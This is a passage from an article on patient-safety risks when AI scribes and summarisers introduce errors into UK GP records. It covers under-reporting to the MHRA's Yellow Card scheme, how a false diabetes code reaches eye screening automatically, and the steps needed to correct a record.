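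*Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, from Avant, another Australian insurer, describes a trainee GP who put a referral letter in the wrong patient's record. The trainee asked the practice manager how to correct the mistake, and the employer then learned that the trainee had used an AI scribe and ChatGPT. The mistake may have had nothing to do with AI, but a colleague who heard how the case ended might hesitate to report a similar one.

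No public coroner's report appears to link a death to an AI error in a GP record. The law firm Hill Dickinson expects AI to feature in more inquests (*AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, 2026). After a man's death, a coroner's report raised concerns about ordinary GP software with the company behind the record system EMIS (Frodsham, 2025, *Alan Mitchell*). According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner raises concerns over system for patients ordering repeat medication*, the software removes a medicine from the repeat list if the patient doesn't reorder it for 12 months, and the man's GP received no notice. The software was following a fixed rule with no approval step, but an AI agent that tidied medication lists could cause the same problem.

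HSSIB's investigation *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* should provide more evidence on how AI scribes have harmed or might harm patients. It covers only hospitals, and HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

### Five reports in a year

The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and devices. It received five reports about AI voice tools in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of HSJ's *Regulator ‘missing many AI incidents’*. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts had expected more because GPs already used these tools widely.

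Reporting was also awkward. HSJ's reporters looked up 23 registered suppliers on the Yellow Card website, which listed only three. The MHRA said people could have used a separate form, and it added the other 20 after HSJ asked. Some staff don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026) reports that people who gave evidence to the National Commission described the same problems.

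Doctors may also disagree about what counts as an incident. The MHRA has asked GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies, but a GP who commented on a Pulse article found this odd because they assumed AI notes were only a first draft. Few doctors would file a report each time they corrected a draft. But if nobody records corrected errors, the MHRA can't tell how often reviewers have to fix a product's mistakes.

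People also tend to under-report because they blame human error instead of the equipment's design, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *‘Mandatory Yellow Card reporting is essential to prevent harm’*. It adds that the number of reports reflects an organisation's reporting culture more than its number of incidents. Suppose two practices each have 40 AI errors a year, and staff report half of them at one practice and one in 20 at the other. The first will have 20 reports and the second will have two, so the practice that is better at reporting will look ten times as dangerous.

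Incident reports can't show how common errors are, or whether one product is safer than another. They are also biased towards errors that somebody noticed, such as a strange diagnosis. Tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone filing a report. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of government-recommended AI scribes on two simulated consultations and found incorrect, incomplete and invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

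A detailed incident report can show how a failure unfolds, including steps that a test would leave out. The London case involved a distraction, a saved file and a letter from another organisation. One case like this is enough to justify changing the save button, even if nobody knows how common such failures are.

### How a wrong diagnosis spreads

The London patient's invitation presumably came from the false entry. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes a system that passes patients' details from GP records to local eye screening services without manual processing and is "entirely reliant" on correct information in the GP's system. According to the guidance *Diabetic eye screening cohort management*, the extract runs monthly and selects people by the diabetes code in their record.

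Automation is useful here. People newly diagnosed with diabetes should have their eyes screened within three months of the screening service learning of the diagnosis, and a second manual check could delay some screenings. It would be better for the practice to confirm the diagnosis before saving the code, because later systems treat a saved code as correct.

Errors can also reach a GP practice through hospital letters. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital has used AI to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). A clinician is supposed to sign off each letter. If the clinician misses an error, the GP practice's AI may repeat it in a summary, and a worker who compares the summary with the letter will find no discrepancy. The Royal College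 of GPs wants an independent safety evaluation before wider use.

### What correcting the record takes

Deleting the word "diabetes" wouldn't have been enough. A full correction for the London patient would involve these steps:

1. Find every diagnosis and medicine that came from the false summary, and mark each as an error so that staff can trace any decision based on it.
2. Find the real hospital document and summarise it properly, because the false summary left out his tonsillitis.
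3. Tell the screening service and anyone else who received the false information.
4. Check the next monthly extract to make sure he isn't on it.
5. Search for other patients with the same kind of error.

The third step gets harder with time. *Diabetic eye screening managing the screening register* requires a clinical lead to review the case before the service removes anyone who has already attended screening and received a result. The London patient would have been harder to remove if he had gone to his appointment. Corrections may also fail to reach every copy. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *John Spencer*, a coroner's report that doesn't involve AI, describes how incompatible systems can stop a GP's summary from reaching an out-of-hours service. The same problem could stop a corrected summary.

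The fifth step can be the largest. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 records would take one person more than two working weeks. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi cite two software faults that did not involve AI. A 2018 fault in the document software Docman left practices reviewing thousands of documents by hand, and a coding error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, affected up to 270,000 people. Grimes and Oskrochi, who sell compliance services, argue that GP practices often lack the safety staff that hospitals have.

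A practice can shorten that search if its software labels every AI-produced entry. The London patient traced his false diagnosis through such a label, and his practice could have used the same label to find Annie's other summaries.
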